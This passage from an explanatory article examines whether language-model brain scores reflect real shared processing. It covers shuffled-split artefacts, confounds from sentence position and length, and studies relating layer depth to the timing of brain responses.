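Suppose a brain signal is 1 above its average during A1 and A3, and average throughout passage B. If A2 is the test sentence, the smallest coefficients that fit the other five sentences are 0.62, 0.52 and 0.62 on the first three features and 0 on the rest. They predict a signal 1.13 above average for A2, even though the table contains no information about what any sentence means. If the whole of passage A is in the test set, the first three features are 0 in all the training data, so the regression cannot learn anything about them and predicts the average. OASM therefore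 has no predictive power under contiguous splits.

Under shuffled splits, it had a higher R² than GPT2-XL in both Pereira experiments. To find out how far the two models explained the same variance, Feghhi and colleagues also fitted them together and calculated

share accounted for = 1 − (R² of both − R² of OASM) / R² of GPT2-XL.

If OASM scores 0.10, GPT2-XL scores 0.08 and the two together score 0.115, GPT2-XL adds 0.015 to OASM's score. OASM would then account for the other 0.065, or 81 per cent, of what GPT2-XL explains. The actual shares were 81.5 per cent in the first experiment and 62.7 per cent in the second.

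These shares are an imperfect measure of persistence. Sentences from one passage are also related in meaning, so some of the variance that both models explain could come from language, as Feghhi and colleagues acknowledge. Because the data can't separate the two sources, a high score under shuffled splits isn't evidence for either.

Shuffling also changed which layers scored best. GPT2-XL's early and late layers scored highest under shuffled splits, while its middle layers scored highest under contiguous splits and lowest under shuffled ones. Across layers, the correlation between the two sets of scores was −0.929 in one experiment and −0.764 in the other. These correlations are less certain than the number of layers suggests, because scores vary smoothly with depth. Still, using shuffled splits to choose the most brain-like layer would have meant choosing one of the worst layers under contiguous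 splits.

### What remained with whole passages held out

With contiguous splits, GPT2-XL's average R² was only about 0.03. This figure makes no allowance for noise in the recordings, so it isn't comparable with the 100 per cent. Feghhi and colleagues then tested how much of it simpler features could explain. They used the sentence's position in its passage, its length in words, and static word embeddings, which give a word the same vector in every context:

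| Predictors | R², first experiment | R², second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL alone | 0.0315 | 0.0371 |
| Position and length | 0.0134 | 0.0314 |
| Position, length and static embeddings | 0.0248 | 0.0395 |
| The same, plus word senses and syntax | 0.0268 | 0.0425 |
| All of these, plus GPT2-XL | 0.0319 | 0.0449 |

In the second experiment, position, length and static embeddings predicted the recordings better than GPT2-XL did. When the researchers chose the best combination of predictors separately for each voxel (a small cube of brain tissue), these three accounted for 81 and 90 per cent of what GPT2-XL explained in the two experiments. GPT2-XL still added something in both, so its activations may contain contextual information that helps predict the recordings. That contribution could be larger than it looks, because each state has 1,600 entries and it is hard to fit a model to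 that many with only a few hundred noisy samples.

For untrained GPT2-XL, position and length accounted for 98 and 100 per cent of the fit. A network can represent both without having been trained on language. The model adds a position-specific vector to each token's embedding, so sentences at the same position in their passages have similar states. The first MLP block introduces the effect of length, because its nonlinear function turns inputs that average zero into outputs with a positive average. The residual stream carries this offset, and the researchers summed the states of all the tokens in a sentence, so longer sentences had larger totals. The high score of untrained models on these data is therefore not evidence that the transformer architecture computes as the brain does.

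Results were similar on the other two datasets. In the electrode recordings, a word's position in its sentence accounted for 82 per cent of what trained GPT2-XL explained. In the story recordings, OASM's R² was about 104 times GPT2-XL's under shuffled splits, and GPT2-XL did no better than predicting the average when whole stories were held out.

### The follow-up and a reply

Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains*, extended the analysis to 45 models. They confirmed that shuffling reversed the ranking of layers in the Pereira data, with correlations from −0.60 to −0.86 depending on how they combined the tokens of a sentence. They also tested whether models that are better at next-word prediction have higher brain scores. Under contiguous splits, the correlation was significant only when they included two static embedding models,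 which did badly on both measures, and it disappeared among the models that use context.

A second result depended on how each sentence was represented. Schrimpf and colleagues had found that models that read only the preceding context, such as GPT-2, predicted brain recordings better than models that read context in both directions, such as BERT. They represented each sentence by the state of its last token. Using the same representation, Hadidi and colleagues found that the GPT-like model had a significant advantage in 51 per cent of comparisons, even under contiguous splits. When they averaged or summed over all the tokens instead, the figure fell below 10 per cent.

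The neuroscientist Samuel Nastase reviewed a preprint of this study in *Open reviews* (2025). He called the criticism of shuffled splits "unequivocally correct" but worried that readers would apply it to the whole field, when many laboratories already used contiguous splits or tested on new stories. He also pointed out that the three datasets are small and unusual, and that studies with about 100 participants had found a link between next-word prediction and brain scores. The final paper limits its conclusions accordingly. It reviewed 28 studies that used other datasets, and only one had shuffled the data.

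Nastase also objected that the researchers set negative R² values to zero for each voxel before averaging, which can hide poor predictions. The published version does this only to each participant's average. He worried that slow drifts in the scanner signal might explain OASM's success. According to Hadidi and colleagues, slow drifts had already been removed from their data, so the remaining persistence was enough to cause the problem.

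Even with better splits, predictive fit can have a simple explanation. *Neural Language Models are not Born Equal to Fit Brain Data* (Pasquiou, Lakretz and colleagues, 2022) used brain scans of 51 people listening to *The Little Prince* and held out whole scanning runs of about ten minutes. Untrained models still predicted brain activity better than chance. A fixed random vector for each word also did better than chance, presumably because the brain responds similarly to repetitions of a word. Training improved the scores, especially for transformers, so the trained models captured something beyond word identity. But how well a model predicted words was a poor guide to how well it predicted brain activity.

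The effect of position is harder to interpret. *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language* (2025) reports that models without positional information match brain activity significantly less well. But removing positional information also removes word order, so the match could be worse because the models lost linguistic information. Hadidi and colleagues raise the same difficulty for the electrode data, where activity rises over a sentence as its meaning builds up. A position feature could predict that rise even if the brain were responding to meaning.

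Practice has since changed. *Language, Not Code Abstraction* (2026) describes a version of the public Brain-Score benchmark that groups the Pereira data by passage, the Blank data by story and the Fedorenko data by sentence. This version still splits a fourth dataset at random, but that dataset consists of 1,000 separate six-word sentences that don't belong to passages.

### Layer order and the timing of brain responses

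A high brain score shows at most that a model and a brain contain related information. Raugel, d'Ascoli and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and context steer LLMs along the same computational path*, make the stronger claim that the two process language in the same order. They used recordings of three people who each listened to ten hours of audiobooks during magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the brain's magnetic fields many times a second. Unlike most such studies, they predicted a layer's activations (reduced to 50 principal components) from the brain signals, fitting a separate regression for each time point from 2.5 seconds before a word began to 3 seconds after.

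They then calculated a "temporal score" in three steps:

1. They took nine equally spaced layers, from 10 to 90 per cent of the model's depth.
2. For each layer, they found the times at which the fit was at least 95 per cent of its peak, and averaged these times to get T_max.
3. They calculated the Pearson correlation between the nine values of T_max and the nine depths.

The average score over nine models was 0.99, and the lowest, for GPT2-XL, was 0.85, so deeper layers matched later brain activity. The score measures how steadily T_max rises, regardless of the size of the increase. Values rising in one-millisecond steps from 400 to 408 milliseconds would score exactly 1. Because the score is a correlation between two trends over only nine points, the reported p-value of less than one in a million is not reliable. Still, the delay rose with depth across models and in each of the three listeners,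 so the trend is unlikely to be due to chance.

Raugel and colleagues ran several controls:

| Model | Condition | Temporal score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2 3B | No context before the word | 0.19 |
| Llama-3.2 3B | 1,000 words of context | 0.93 |
| Pythia | 14 million parameters | 0.44 |
| Pythia | 12 billion parameters | 0.96 |
| Llama-3-8B | Most predictable quarter of words | 0.92 |
| Llama-3-8B | Least predictable quarter of words | 0.83 |

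Untrained models showed no such alignment, and the scores for BERT and RoBERTa were not significant. The order therefore depends on training and context, and doesn't arise in every stack of layers. The comparison of model sizes is less clear because the smallest Pythia model has only six layers, too few to supply nine different ones.

These controls do not rule out a simpler explanation. Early residual stream states mostly contain the word's identity, later layers add what the context implies, and the states in between contain some of each. Suppose the brain responds to a word's identity first and to its meaning in context later. The middle layers would then match brain activity at intermediate times, even if the brain had no intermediate steps like theirs.

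For example, suppose the fit to word identity follows a bell curve that peaks at 300 milliseconds, and the fit to contextual meaning follows one that peaks at 500, each with a standard deviation of 200. Suppose also that the fit for each of nine layers is a weighted average of the two curves, with the weight on contextual meaning rising with depth from 10 to 90 per cent in steps of 10. The layers' fits then peak at 313, 330, 350, 374, 400, 426, 450, 470 and 487 milliseconds, and the correlation between peak time and depth is 0.998. Two ordered trends can therefore produce a nearly perfect temporal score without a shared sequence of computations. This explanation also fits the controls, since neither an untrained model nor one without context represents contextual meaning.

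Goldstein, Ham and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal structure of natural language processing in the human brain*, tested an explanation of this kind. They recorded from electrodes in nine epilepsy patients listening to a 30-minute podcast and predicted the signals from GPT2-XL's activations. For words the model predicted correctly, a layer's depth correlated at 0.85 with the time of its best fit in the inferior frontal gyrus, a language region. They took each word's activations from the token before it, so early layers might represent the previous word, late layers the predicted word, and middle layers a mixture.

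To test this, they replaced the 46 layers between the first and last with points on a straight line between those two layers' states, and repeated this 10,000 times with different points. The real layers gave a significantly higher correlation (p < 0.01), which is evidence against the simplest mixture. Raugel and colleagues report no equivalent control.

The control could be too easy to beat, however, because states usually get longer with depth. If the last layer's states were ten times as long as the first layer's, the last layer would contribute about 91 per cent of the point halfway between them. Most of the artificial layers would then peak at nearly the same time as the last one, which would lower their correlation. Goldstein and colleagues don't mention rescaling the two layers first. A straight line also can't represent a mixture of three or more kinds of content that enter at different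 depths.

Their results for words that the model failed to predict only partly support the mixture explanation. In the anterior superior temporal gyrus, another language region, the correlation fell from 0.92 to 0.09, as the explanation implies, because the late layers would then represent the wrong word. But in the inferior frontal gyrus it stayed at 0.81, which is harder to explain this way.

Information carried from layer to layer could also explain why many layers predict the same brain regions. *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (2026) concludes that this persistence fits its fMRI results better than a one-to-one match between model depth and levels of processing in the cortex.

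A more direct test would use each layer's update in place of its state. If the brain and the model went through similar steps, layer 20's update should match later brain activity than layer 10's does, even after the regression accounts for the state each layer received. Neither timing study reports this analysis.
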